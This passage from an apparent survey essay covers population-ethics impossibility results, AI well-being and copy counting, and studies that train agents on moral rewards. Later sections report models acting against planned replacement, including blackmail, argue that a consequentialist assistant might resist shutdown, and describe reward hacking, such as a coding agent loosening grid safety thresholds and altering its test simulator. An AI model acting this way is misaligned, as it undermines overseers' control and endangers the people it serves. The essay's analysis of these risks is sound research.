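Some economists have proposed subtracting a fixed critical level from everyone's well-being before adding. With a critical level of 5, a life at 0.1 counts as −4.9, and the huge population no longer has the highest total. But adding 100 people at 4 now lowers the total by 100, while adding one person at −50 lowers it by only 55. The proposal therefore implies that adding a tormented person can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living, which Arrhenius (2000) calls the Sadistic Conclusion in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*.

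Yew-Kwang Ng's compromise, which behaves like the total for small populations and the average for large ones, has the same flaw. It can favour adding a person with negative well-being over adding people with positive well-being. In Arrhenius's example, one person has a well-being of 100. Adding two people at 1 gives a score of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94.

### An impossibility theorem

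Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no rule can avoid every result of this kind. Eckersley presents the simplest, which has four conditions:

- **Quality.** Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living does not make things worse.
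- **Inequality aversion.** Take some people at a high level and others at a low one. If the second group is large enough, it would be at least as good for everyone in a population of the same size to have the same level, anywhere between the two.
- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.

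The conditions cannot all hold, though each sounds modest on its own. Suppose that 1,000 people at welfare level 100 meet the quality condition, and that any life with a welfare level up to 3 is barely worth living.

| World | First 1,000 people | Another million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | do not exist |
| 2 | 101 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |

World 2 is not worse than World 1, by dominance addition. World 3 is at least as good as World 2, by inequality aversion, if a million extra people are enough. (If they aren't, we can add more.) World 4 is better than World 3, by egalitarian dominance. So World 4 must be better than World 1, but the quality condition requires World 1 to be at least as good as World 4.

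No rule can meet all the conditions. The total and priority rules break the quality condition. The average and maximin rules break dominance addition, because the million newcomers lower the average and the minimum.

Better measurement won't remove the conflict, because Arrhenius's 2011 theorem uses weaker conditions and holds even if we know everyone's well-being exactly and can compare it perfectly. Denying that "better than" is transitive doesn't help much either. We could then rank World 4 above World 3, and so on down to World 1, without ranking World 4 above World 1. But Arrhenius argues that the conflict would return in terms of what we should choose, with every available option forbidden.

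### Objectives that leave some comparisons open

Eckersley concludes that machines making high-stakes decisions about people should not use a single complete ranking of outcomes. He doubts that they could avoid the theorem by learning their objective from people, because human supervisors comparing outcomes pair by pair will run into the same conflicts. Setting an exchange rate between total and average well-being also fails, because a rate that seems sensible today could make the average irrelevant if technology allowed a vastly larger population.

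A designer could give up one of the conditions, as some philosophers do when they accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while people disagree so deeply about it.

Eckersley suggests two ways to make the objective uncertain. One is a partial order, which can leave two outcomes incomparable. He proves that at least two comparisons must stay open to break the loop of four worlds, because if only one is open, the other three together settle it.

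The other way is to give each comparison a probability, such as a 70% chance that World 1 is better than World 4. Any complete ranking breaks at least one of the four comparisons, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least 1. At least one of these probabilities is therefore 25% or more. In a loop of *m* comparisons, at least one is 1/*m* or more.

A machine with an uncertain objective also needs a rule for acting. Eckersley suggests that it take the action most likely to be best if that action is more likely than any other by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Suppose the assistant is 55% confident in the total rule and 45% confident in maximin. Plan A is then 55% likely to be best and Plan B 45%. If the required margin is 20 percentage points, Plan A's 10-point lead is too small, so the assistant asks a doctor.

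This is sensible when a doctor is available and has time to think. But if human judgements conflict in the way Eckersley describes, the doctor's answers may be inconsistent too. Doing nothing while waiting is also a choice, and it could leave both patients worse off than any of the three plans.

Arrhenius raises a more basic objection to partial orders. He asks why someone who cares only about well-being, and can compare it between people, would find a very happy population incomparable with one whose lives are barely worth living. Incomparability is easier to defend if other values, such as liberty, also count. His 2011 theorem shows that no ranking, complete or incomplete, meets all its conditions. A ranking that leaves two populations incomparable fails any condition that requires one to be at least as good as the other. Eckersley's machine would avoid contradicting our moral beliefs outright,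 but it would not satisfy them all.

The theorem also gives no reason to avoid a complete ranking for Ana and Ben, since neither patient's existence is at stake. The reason for uncertainty in their case is ordinary disagreement over whether to choose Plan A or Plan B.

### Animals and future people

None of these rules determines whose well-being to include. If the target is pleasure and pain, it is hard to justify leaving out animals that feel them. But including animals can greatly change the result, because there are so many. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) says that farming, research and similar industries kill hundreds of billions of vertebrates and trillions of invertebrates a year. If a trillion insects each had a thousandth of a person's well-being, they would together count as much as a billion people.

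Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, considers the implication for utilitarians that enough slightly happy insects could have more total happiness than a large population of happy people. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, review three books on the moral standing of animals and machines, and argue that if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves "radical deprioritization". Some readers will see this as a discovery about what we owe insects, and others as a reason to reject the principles.

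A hospital that trains its assistant on people's preferences may leave animals out without deciding to. The assistant would then consider animals only as far as people care about them. Future people may be left out in the same way. Eckersley warns that pooling existing people's preferences may commit a machine to a moral view that gives too little weight to those who come later. But including future people makes the impossibility theorem harder to avoid, because present decisions affect how many of them there will be.

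### Whether AI systems have well-being

An AI system's well-being might also belong in the total. In their paper *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some systems may have well-being even if they feel nothing. Their main example is the language agent, a language model connected to memory, goals and a process for making plans. One such agent in a simulated town had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the residents, asked what activities they would like and used their suggestions.

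On most theories of belief and desire, states that guide behaviour in the right way are beliefs and desires, whether or not they feel like anything, so the agent wanted to hold the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then claim that anything that can have a good that makes a life go better has well-being. On a desire theory, getting what one wants is such a good. On an objective-list theory, knowledge and achievement are also such goods, and an agent could have them without consciousness.

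Many philosophers hold that only a conscious being can have well-being. Some think that nothing can benefit us unless it affects how our lives feel. Others accept that something can benefit us without affecting how our lives feel, but think that only beings capable of feeling can benefit in this way.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply with the example of someone whose desires come true while she is in a dreamless sleep. Her life seems to have improved, although she felt nothing. A defender of the consciousness requirement can answer that she is still capable of feeling. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that a being might never use this capacity, and it would be odd if an unused capacity determined whether its life could improve.

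They also imagine a being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. If we gave it one constant experience of a white visual field, its satisfied desires would seem to matter no more than before. This counts against the view that consciousness of any kind is what makes other goods count. Hedonists can accept the result, because they don't think satisfied desires count by themselves and wouldn't expect a neutral experience to add anything.

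Their view may also attribute well-being to too many things. A novelist may work out what her characters would do, given their beliefs and desires, but the characters do not have well-being. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a being lacks real desires if someone else's thoughts about its behaviour explain what it does, as with a puppet. That excludes the characters, but it may also exclude language agents, because the underlying model works out what an agent with the given memories and goals would do, much as the novelist does. If the model has thoughts that explain the agent's behaviour, the agent may lack real desires too.

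Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not claim certainty and recommend extreme caution. Long and colleagues see a realistic possibility that some AI systems will matter morally by about 2035, either because they are conscious or because they are sufficiently sophisticated agents. They warn that mistakes in either direction could do serious harm. It would be cruel to ignore a machine that can suffer, but patients could be hurt if some of their scarce care went to a machine that can't.

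### Counting copies

Copying the assistant could make this second mistake very large. Suppose Plan B requires 1,000 copies of the assistant and Plans A and C require one. If each copy has a well-being of 0.01, Plan A's total rises from 3 to 3.01, and Plan B's rises from 2 to 12. Under the total rule, B is now the best plan, although nothing has changed for either patient. B would still be best if there were only a 20% chance that the copies had any well-being, since its expected total would be 4.

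Plan A still ranks first under the average rule, because the copies lower Plan B's average to 0.012. Plan B still ranks first under maximin, with Ben remaining the worst off at 0.

Copies that exist under every plan and are equally well off under each add the same amount to every total, so they don't change the ranking. Counting copies becomes dangerous when the assistant controls how many there are. Starting another million copies at 0.01 each would add 10,000 to the total, far more than the assistant could gain by treating Ana and Ben. Copies could also distort an objective based on preferences. Under the earlier points system, three copies that ranked Plan B first, A second and C third would make B the winner with 7 points.

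It isn't clear how many individuals there are to count. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether an agent that starts seventeen instances of itself is one agent or seventeen, and whether to count by model, by instance or by shared goals. A single model on one group of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, according to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026).

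Experts have tried to forecast when digital minds might together have as much capacity for welfare as a thousand, or a trillion, people. Caviola and Saad (2025) acknowledge in *Futures with Digital Minds* that this question assumes welfare capacities can be added up and compared between people and machines, and that neither assumption is obviously right.

A designer might treat identical copies as a single individual, so that a thousand copies weighted at 0.01 each would contribute about 0.01 in total instead of 10. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes something similar for an agent's concern for itself. The agent weights everyone's well-being by how much of its own pattern of memories, skills and traits they carry, and identical copies split the weight for what they share. On this view, shutting down 999 identical copies is more like closing browser tabs than killing 999 people, but becomes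 less so as the copies acquire their own memories.

Hendrycks designed these weights to describe what an agent has reason to care about for its own sake, and they are harder to justify in an impartial total. If a thousand identical copies were each in pain, a hedonist would have good reason to count a thousand pains. Without settling this question, a hospital can reduce the practical problem by fixing the number of copies in advance and keeping it outside the assistant's control. The copies' well-being would then affect the choice only if one plan treated them better than another.

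## Training agents on moral rewards and testing what they learned

Once a hospital has chosen a target and an aggregation rule, it still has to turn them into a signal its assistant can use. Designers have done this by writing a utility function by hand, adding up the payoffs of everyone in a game, asking another model for its moral judgement, or writing a constitution for a model to follow. A hand-written utility function or a sum of payoffs can score outcomes directly, because a simulation records who survived or how many points each player won. Designers apply moral judgements and constitutions to what a model says, without observing what would have happened next.

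### A utility written by hand

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, study simulated rescue robots that may depart from their orders on moral grounds. A user tells the robot to rescue one particular victim, and it may come across others on the way. It has to reach each victim within 45 units of time, can carry two at once, and must bring them to a safe haven. The utilitarian robot scores a state of the world, *s*, like this:

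$$U(s) = 100\,\text{rescued} + 50\,\text{carrying} - 100\,\text{dead} - \text{hazard exposure} - \text{time}$$

The designers set these weights by hand, and the robot learns nothing. Whenever it passes near another victim, it compares its current score with the score it would have just after picking that victim up, and makes the detour if the second score is higher.

Suppose 20 units of time have passed and the robot is 20 moves from John, its assigned victim. Sheila is 4 moves away in the opposite direction. The present state scores −20, and the state after picking up Sheila scores 50 − 24 = 26, so the robot turns round. It is then 24 moves from John and would reach him at time 48, which is too late. If it had kept going, it would have reached John at 40 and a third victim, three moves beyond him, at 43. The direct route saves these two people and loses Sheila, while the detour saves only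 her. Leaving out travel time, the robot's formula gives the direct route 100 and the detour −100. The robot chooses the worse route because its forecast goes no further than picking up Sheila.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran five kinds of robot on 1,000 random maps with hazardous areas. The utilitarian robot rescued more people than one that followed orders, but it completed its assigned rescue least often. The "dutiful" robot stayed out of hazardous areas and made a detour only if it could still reach its assigned victim in time. When hazards slowed the robots down, it rescued the most people on average and completed 81% of its assigned rescues. When hazards did not slow them down, it still completed 81%, compared with 63% for the utilitarian robot. A robot that avoided hazards but did not make sure it could reach its assigned victim in time completed 51%.

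These results count against short-sighted maximising, and a utilitarian can accept them. A robot that could compare complete missions by the same formula would never choose a worse one. If no robot can do that in time, a utilitarian has good reason to build the dutiful robot, because it saves more people. The results also show how much the robot's behaviour depends on the bridging terms in a hand-written utility. Being carried is worth 50 points only because it usually leads to rescue, but the robot collects those points before anyone is safe.

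### Adding up payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a language model with moral rewards instead of coding its choices. The model plays the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against an opponent. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do.

| Model | Opponent | Model's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Sum |
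|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| defects | cooperates | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| defects | defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The selfish reward is the model's own payoff, and defecting raises it by 1 whatever the opponent does. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both payoffs, and cooperating raises it by 2 whatever the opponent does. The rule-based reward penalises the model for defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round, regardless of the payoffs.

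Against a cooperative opponent, the two moral rewards favour the same behaviour, so watching such a game would not reveal which one a model had learned. They differ when the opponent always defects. The utilitarian reward still favours cooperating, since a sum of 4 is better than 2, even though the opponent takes all 4. The rule-based reward is the same for either choice, because the opponent has not cooperated. (A utilitarian who looked further ahead might defect for a while if this would teach the opponent to cooperate.)

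Only the summed reward is a consequentialist objective, and it is also impartial between the two players. But it adds up points, so the designer has to assume that a point is worth the same to each player.

Tennant and colleagues report that moral rewards can make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it has developed, and that some of the moral strategies carry over to other games with payoff tables. It is less clear whether this amounts to learning a moral theory. In later work on moral dilemmas, An and Du object that the training was long and the test games were similar to the training game.

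Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used utility functions to calculate the best choices for two imaginary players of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, then trained GPT-4o to imitate those choices. One player is purely selfish. The other, which economists call *homo moralis*, gives some weight to its own payoff and some to the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does. With the payoffs in the table, a player gains 1 in the round by defecting, but universal cooperation gives each player 2 more than universal defection. If both players choose at the same time, *homo moralis* cooperates once it gives more than a third of the weight to the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does.

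This is closer to Kant's question of what would happen if everyone did the same than to Bentham's sum of pleasures. The training also never shows GPT-4o the utility function. A model can imitate the choices correctly without doing the calculation that produced them.

### A model's judgement as the reward

Most moral decisions don't come with a table of payoffs, so *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) takes its rewards from a classifier, a model trained to recognise whether an answer conforms to a given moral value. The reward is the probability the classifier assigns to the answer being good, so an answer rated 90% likely to be good earns 0.9. The study trained a 12-billion-parameter language model five times in this way, each time with a different moral value, and the resulting models learned to write answers that the classifiers score highly.

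An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, tried to teach whole moral theories. They took 680 dilemmas, each with two possible actions, on which human annotators disagreed. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every dilemma as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist, who asks what a person of good character would do. Its choices became the labels. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but will soon be able to. The utilitarian label is to kill him, and the other two are to spare him.

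A utilitarian could fairly object to that label, because the dilemma omits how many people the soldier might go on to kill and whether anyone could take him prisoner. The label records what Claude thinks a utilitarian would do with very little information.

An and Du used these labels to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning. It earned 3 points for choosing the labelled action, lost 1 for choosing the other and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 for each keyword in its reasoning that was associated with the theory, up to 2 points. A wrong choice could therefore earn at most 1 point, less than a right choice with no keywords.

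They trained a separate copy for each theory on 119 dilemmas where the theories disagree, and tested it on 50 others with a prompt that mentioned no theory. The scores in each row add up to 1, apart from rounding:

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarian labels | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
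| Trained on deontological labels | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

The utilitarian copy gained 0.757 and the deontological copy 0.450. Training on the virtue labels produced no improvement, perhaps because the model already leaned towards virtue ethics.

A score of 0.964 does not mean that the model gave the utilitarian answer 96% of the time. An and Du first measure how often the model's choices agree with each theory *f*, and call this *s*. They then convert the three results into shares:

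$$\text{score}_f = \frac{e^{s_f/\tau}}{\sum_g e^{s_g/\tau}}$$

The constant τ controls how much the formula exaggerates differences. Suppose a model agrees with the utilitarian labels 90% of the time and with each of the other two sets 50% of the time. Its utilitarian score is 0.96 if τ is 0.1, but only 0.43 if τ is 1. The table is good evidence of a large shift towards the utilitarian labels, but it doesn't show how many answers were utilitarian.

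Each reported score is also the copy's best on the test dilemmas at any point in training. This makes little difference for the utilitarian copy, which peaked at the last step. The deontological copy peaked halfway through and then got worse, so its reported 0.657 is higher than its score at the end of training.

The utilitarian copy may have learned to compare outcomes, but a simple preference for the second action could explain part of its success. Across the dataset, the deontological label falls on the first action in 75% of dilemmas and the utilitarian label in only 59%. Where the two labels differ, the utilitarian label must therefore fall on the second action more often than the deontological one does, so a model could score better by favouring the second action. Swapping the order of the actions would test this. Even if the model did learn to compare outcomes, its training objective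 was not consequentialist, because the reward depended on matching a label and the model's answer had no consequences for the soldier.

### Training on a written constitution

A designer can also write the moral theory down as a set of principles, called a constitution. In constitutional training, a model answers a question, a second model criticises and rewrites the answer using those principles, and the first model learns to give the rewritten answer. *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared four constitutions. Three express consequentialism, Kantian deontology and virtue ethics respectively. The fourth, the "subordinate" constitution, requires the model to accept human authority and the role people give it.

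The consequentialist constitution defines an act as right if it brings about the best outcomes, given a theory of value and a view of whose outcomes matter. It draws on Bentham and Mill, but it does not specify the target or aggregation rule numerically, so two models that followed it faithfully could choose different plans for Ana and Ben.

Del Pinal and colleagues first trained a Mistral model with seven billion parameters to be helpful but not safe. More than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. For each constitution, they trained a broad version on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 rewritten answers to many kinds of harmful request. They also trained two narrow versions, one in which all the harmful requests concerned harassment and one in which they all concerned illegal acts.

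Narrow training, which covered only harassment, also made the model safer on other harms. On a test that covered weapons, cybercrime, misinformation and other harms, even the worst narrow version gave unsafe answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. The ranking of the constitutions depended on whether the training was broad or narrow. Among the broad versions, virtue ethics was safest, followed by consequentialism and deontology, which were about equal, and then the subordinate constitution. Among the narrow versions, the consequentialist one was safest. On misinformation, the broad versions of the three moral theories did equally well, but the narrow consequentialist version did worse than the other two.

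All these theories condemn harassment, so safe answers can't show which one a model has learned. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore gave the models 360 statements about ethics and asked whether they would say each one. One statement endorses always following precise rules, even when breaking them would do less harm, and a consequentialist should reject it. Each model was scored out of 8, with up to 4 points for how high its own theory ranked among the four outlooks by the model's agreement, and up to 4 for how its agreement with that theory ranked against the other models'.

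| Constitution | Broad training | Narrow training |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 8 | 7 |
| Deontological | 6 | 8 |
| Virtue ethics | 8 | 8 |
| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

The scores use ranks, so a tiny lead counts as much as a large one. But the direction of change supports the scores. Consequentialist training made the model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and deontological training did the opposite. The original model already agreed with virtue ethics, as An and Du's model did, so high scores on virtue ethics are less informative.

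Training a model to refuse to help with harassment, using refusals that follow a consequentialist text, changes what it says about rules in general. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that models learn many characters from their original training data, and that later training brings one of them out. A simpler explanation is that the rewritten refusals gave consequentialist reasons and the model learned to talk that way. The test statements can't distinguish these explanations, because they measure what a model would say, not what it would do if its choice left a patient worse off.

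### Virtue, obedience and safety

Two of these researchers and a new co-author did test behaviour in a second study, *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026). They compared the virtue and subordinate constitutions with a generic one under which a model should be helpful and harmless. They asked whether the virtues we admire in people would be dangerous in a very capable machine. The Aristotelian virtue ethics they use encourages an agent to pursue excellence, improve itself and expect good reasons from anyone who interferes.

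The researchers first gave models 779 statements that would be worrying if a powerful system made them, such as a wish for more influence or for less human monitoring. At every amount of training, virtue training produced worrying answers most often and subordinate training least often. On ordinary harmful requests, however, the subordinate models were the least safe, and the virtuous models refused as reliably as the generic ones. When the researchers added training on the virtue constitution to a model with generic training, it gave worrying answers more often but did not become less safe on ordinary harmful requests.

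Larger models followed the same pattern in simulated workplaces. In one set of 240 scenarios, a model working for an organisation read in its inbox that the staff planned to replace it, restrict its tools or require approval for its actions. The virtuous models acted against these plans more often than the subordinate models did.

The measure is very broad, though. It counts a model as acting against the decision whether the model blackmails a manager, argues, or asks the staff to reconsider. A hospital should worry a great deal about blackmail but hardly at all about a polite objection, so the overall rate is a weaker indicator of danger than the study's title suggests. The study notes that its measure concerns a system's autonomy and potential for control, and does not establish what the system would want to do to people.

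The result about obedience is easier to apply. A subordinate assistant would let a doctor switch it off, but it might also help a doctor hide Ben's complaints of pain. The study didn't include a consequentialist constitution, but a consequentialist assistant would have a reason to resist shutdown whenever it expected patients to do worse without it.

The study also claims that subordination would harm a machine that could flourish. This assumes that flourishing requires autonomy and self-respect. A hedonist would ask whether obedience felt unpleasant, and a desire theorist would ask whether the machine wanted independence.

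### Training under several moral theories

A hospital that can't decide between moral theories could train its assistant on more than one. Philosophers call this situation moral uncertainty, and describe a person's degree of belief in each theory as her credence in it. Earlier writers had discussed moral uncertainty in machines, but Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, turned the idea into training methods. The simplest method gives every theory *i* its own reward *W* and adds these up, weighted by the credences *C*:

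$$R = \sum_i C_i W_i$$

This works only if the rewards share a scale. Suppose the hospital divides its credence between the total rule and maximin, which ranks plans only by how the worst-off patient fares. The total rule gives Plans A, B and C scores of 3, 2 and 1, while maximin gives them −9, 0 and −2. Because the maximin scores are further apart, Plan A has the highest sum only if the hospital's credence in the total rule is above 90%. Multiplying every maximin score by ten would leave maximin's ranking of the plans unchanged but raise that threshold to about 99%.

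Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a theory's influence should depend on the agent's credence in it, not on the size of the scores it assigns. One of their methods, variance voting, rescales each theory's scores so that they all have the same average spread over the situations the agent meets. If this were the only choice the hospital ever faced, the agent would need a credence above 66% in the total rule to choose Plan A.

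In their other method, Nash voting, each theory has an equal budget of votes to cast for or against actions over a whole run, and the agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory. If there is only one decision, each theory puts all its votes on its favourite action, so Plan A wins when the credence in the total rule is above 50%. At 60%, the hospital would choose Plan A by Nash voting but Plan B by either of the other methods. A designer who builds in moral uncertainty must therefore also choose how the theories share power.

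The two researchers tested their methods on small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit *X* people, and the agent can do nothing or switch it to a track where it will hit one person. Utilitarianism counts everyone hit, while the deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes. If *X* is large, even a modest credence in utilitarianism should be enough to justify switching. Agents using variance voting behaved this way. Under Nash voting, *X* made no difference when there was a single decision, because both theories used their whole voting budgets whatever the stakes. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row, the theories began to save votes for the more important decision.

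In a second version, the agent can also push a large man in front of the trolley, and the other track has two people on it. The theories score the options as follows:

| Theory | Push the man | Switch, hitting two | Do nothing, hitting *X* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −*X* |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Switching is neither theory's first choice, but it is a reasonable compromise if *X* is large and the credences are close. Variance voting often selected it. Nash voting never did, apart from minor irregularities, because the theory with the higher credence could impose its first choice.

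Variance voting has a different fault, which is that adding an option too harmful for either theory to select can change the agent's decision. Ecoffet and Lehman added such a "doomsday" option to the original problem. This increased the spread of the utilitarian scores more than that of the deontological ones. Rescaling then shrank the difference between the utilitarian scores for hitting one person and hitting *X*, so the agent did nothing in many cases where it had previously switched. Arrow's theorem implies that any such fixed voting method must either have some fault of this kind or let one theory decide everything.

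These methods need a score from each theory for every action in every situation. Such scores are easy to supply in a grid world but very hard to supply on a hospital ward, which may be why work on language models has combined values in other ways. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* trains a further model to combine the answers of its five models into one, using a profile of the moral values that apply. An and Du keep their theories in separate copies so that they don't interfere with each other. The dutiful rescue robot excludes any detour that breaks its rules, then chooses among the rest by utility. This avoids the need to put rules and utility on a common scale, but it also means that no number of extra lives could justify breaking a rule.

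With Ecoffet and Lehman's approach, a designer can train the agent under many credences in advance. If the hospital later became more confident in maximin, it could change the credence without retraining the assistant.

### Whether helping persists as its cost rises

Training scores don't show why an agent behaves well. Someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date will probably stop when the date leaves, while someone who cares about the charity will put up with more inconvenience. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) built a test on this idea in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*. They placed two agents in a simulated orchard. The tall agent can pick and eat any fruit. The short one can digest only yellow fruit and can't reach the trees, so it often needs help. Helping takes up the tall agent's time, and the researchers made it take longer by widening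 a desert between the two kinds of fruit.

They gave the tall agent a reward that includes a penalty for doing much better than its companion:

$$r'_{\text{tall}} = r_{\text{tall}} - \beta \max(\tilde{r}_{\text{tall}} - \tilde{r}_{\text{short}},\, 0)$$

Here *r* is the reward for eating, the symbols with a tilde are running totals in which older rewards fade, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In a simplified example where all the rewards are simple totals, the tall agent has 10 and the short one has 4 if the tall agent doesn't help. Helping raises the short agent's total to 7.

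| β | Reward without helping | Reward if helping costs 2 | Reward if helping costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 5.5 | 7.25 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 8.5 | 7.75 | 6 |

An agent with β = 0.75 should help whether the sacrifice is large or small, an agent with β = 0.5 should help only when it is small, and an agent with β = 0.25 should not help in either case. Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained agents with these three values and tested them on deserts of new sizes, some wider than any in training. As the desert grew, the agent with β = 0.75 kept helping more than the agent with β = 0.5, while the agent with β = 0.25 stopped as soon as helping required a larger sacrifice.

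They draw no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition, since an agent might keep helping only because it adjusts poorly to any penalty. To rule this out, they would need to show that the same agent does adjust when the behaviour has no moral significance. They did not run that comparison, and they doubt that their agents would behave differently if the short agent were absent.

The test is also poorly suited to detecting a utilitarian. In the example, the two agents have 14 units between them without help, 15 if helping costs 2, and 13 if it costs 4. A utilitarian would therefore stop helping at the higher cost. The agent with β at 0.75 keeps helping even though this lowers the total, because its reward also penalises inequality. If the test counts persistence as the sign of a moral motive, it will favour this agent over a utilitarian. A better test for a utilitarian would check whether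 it stops helping when the cost to the helper exceeds the benefit to the other agent.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) runs a similar test on language models, using repeated games in which moral norms conflict with the models' own payoffs. The games are the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pot. Even when the game had an explicit moral context, the models often failed to behave morally, particularly if doing so lowered their payoffs. This is good evidence that a model's moral answers do not guarantee moral choices, but weaker evidence that models are selfish, since a model may assume its task is to maximise its score.

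### What stated reasons can show

Language models can explain their choices, so researchers can also check whether those explanations appeal to outcomes or to rules. An assistant sounds utilitarian if it recommends Plan A because that plan gives the highest total, and deontological if it recommends Plan B because doctors must not expose Ben to terrible suffering.

An and Du's training method rewards keywords, so their trained model's utilitarian language partly results from that reward and is poor evidence of how the model made its choice. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, uses another language model to grade a model's full reasoning, including whether that reasoning supports the action. A high grade is harder to get with keywords alone. But nobody has checked the grader against human moral judgements, and Singh warns that a model could learn to score well by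 mentioning ethical theories without changing what it does. The grader gave the smallest model almost the same score every time, so the reward provided hardly any guidance on how to act.

A hospital can get better evidence by changing the outcomes and checking whether the assistant's choice changes. Plan A has a higher expected total than Plan B only while Ben's chance of a terrible evening is below 2%, so an assistant that maximises the total should choose A at a 1% chance and B at 3%. An assistant with a rule against exposing anyone to extreme suffering should choose B both times. If the assistant talks about total well-being but chooses A both times, its explanation doesn't describe its choices.

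By running many such comparisons, the hospital could work out which features of the outcomes affect the assistant's choices, and roughly how much. But it could not tell whether the assistant cares about Ana and Ben or has learned what its graders want, because both motives could lead to the same choices wherever the graders also maximise the total.

### Whether training survives a change of persona

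A model may be instructed to play a character whose values differ from the ones its designers tried to teach it. Singh trained three language models on moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma, then tested how they behaved in moral scenarios when their instructions pushed them towards another persona. The clearest result came from the largest model, whose moral training mostly held up, though playing a fictional character still made its choices noticeably less ethical. In a separate comparison, a model trained with the same personas but random rewards became no more resistant to them, which suggests that the resistance came from the moral content of the reward.

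The training lowered the largest model's accuracy on a standard test of everyday moral judgement and duties from 78% to 66.5%, because the model changed its answers about which acts were wrong. A hospital might still accept this drop to get an assistant that is hard to talk out of its values, but it would first want to know which judgements had changed.

Resistance to a new persona shows that a pattern of behaviour is stable, which matters for safety whatever the model's motives. It is weak evidence about those motives, since a model could resist because it has learned to distrust changes to its role. A model that adopts the persona is also hard to interpret, because it may keep its own values while playing a part, as an actor does when she plays a murderer. But an assistant that gives Ben the wrong drug while playing a part still hurts him.

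## What goes wrong when the objective is optimised hard

An assistant can hurt its patients without adopting a new persona, by becoming very good at raising its own score. Designers can rarely measure the outcome they care about directly, so they train the system on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for that outcome. Reward hacking happens when the system scores well on the proxy but fails to bring about the outcome.

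### How a useful measure fails at the extreme

Suppose the hospital wants a patient to have good days and lets the assistant set the sedation level. The proxy reward falls by one each time the patient asks for painkillers. In this invented table, the value of a fatal dose includes the loss of the patient's future.

| Sedation | Requests in a day | Proxy reward | Value to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
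| None | 10 | −10 | −6 |
| Light | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| Moderate | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | −100 |

For the first three levels, fewer requests mean a better day, so doctors who used only these levels would have good evidence that the proxy works. But an assistant that minimises requests and can choose any level will choose the fatal one, because a dead patient makes no requests.

The more plans a system compares, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a flaw in the proxy. Suppose one plan in 10,000 does this and scores higher than every sound plan. An assistant that compares ten random plans has a 0.1% chance of including a flawed one, but an assistant that compares 100,000 will almost certainly include at least one and so choose a flawed plan.

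### Faulty measures, tampering and wrong targets

Counting requests is a faulty way to measure comfort, because the fatal dose reduces the count to zero without making patients comfortable. Lowering patients' expectations to raise their measured happiness exploits a similar fault.

Tampering is interference with the process that produces the score. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. The hospital's assistant could similarly delete requests from the log.

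*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a hypothetical example that combines both problems. A coding agent maintains the software for a power grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent exploits the outage count, a faulty measure, by loosening the thresholds, which makes outages rarer but increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout. It then tampers with the tests by changing the simulator so that its code still passes.

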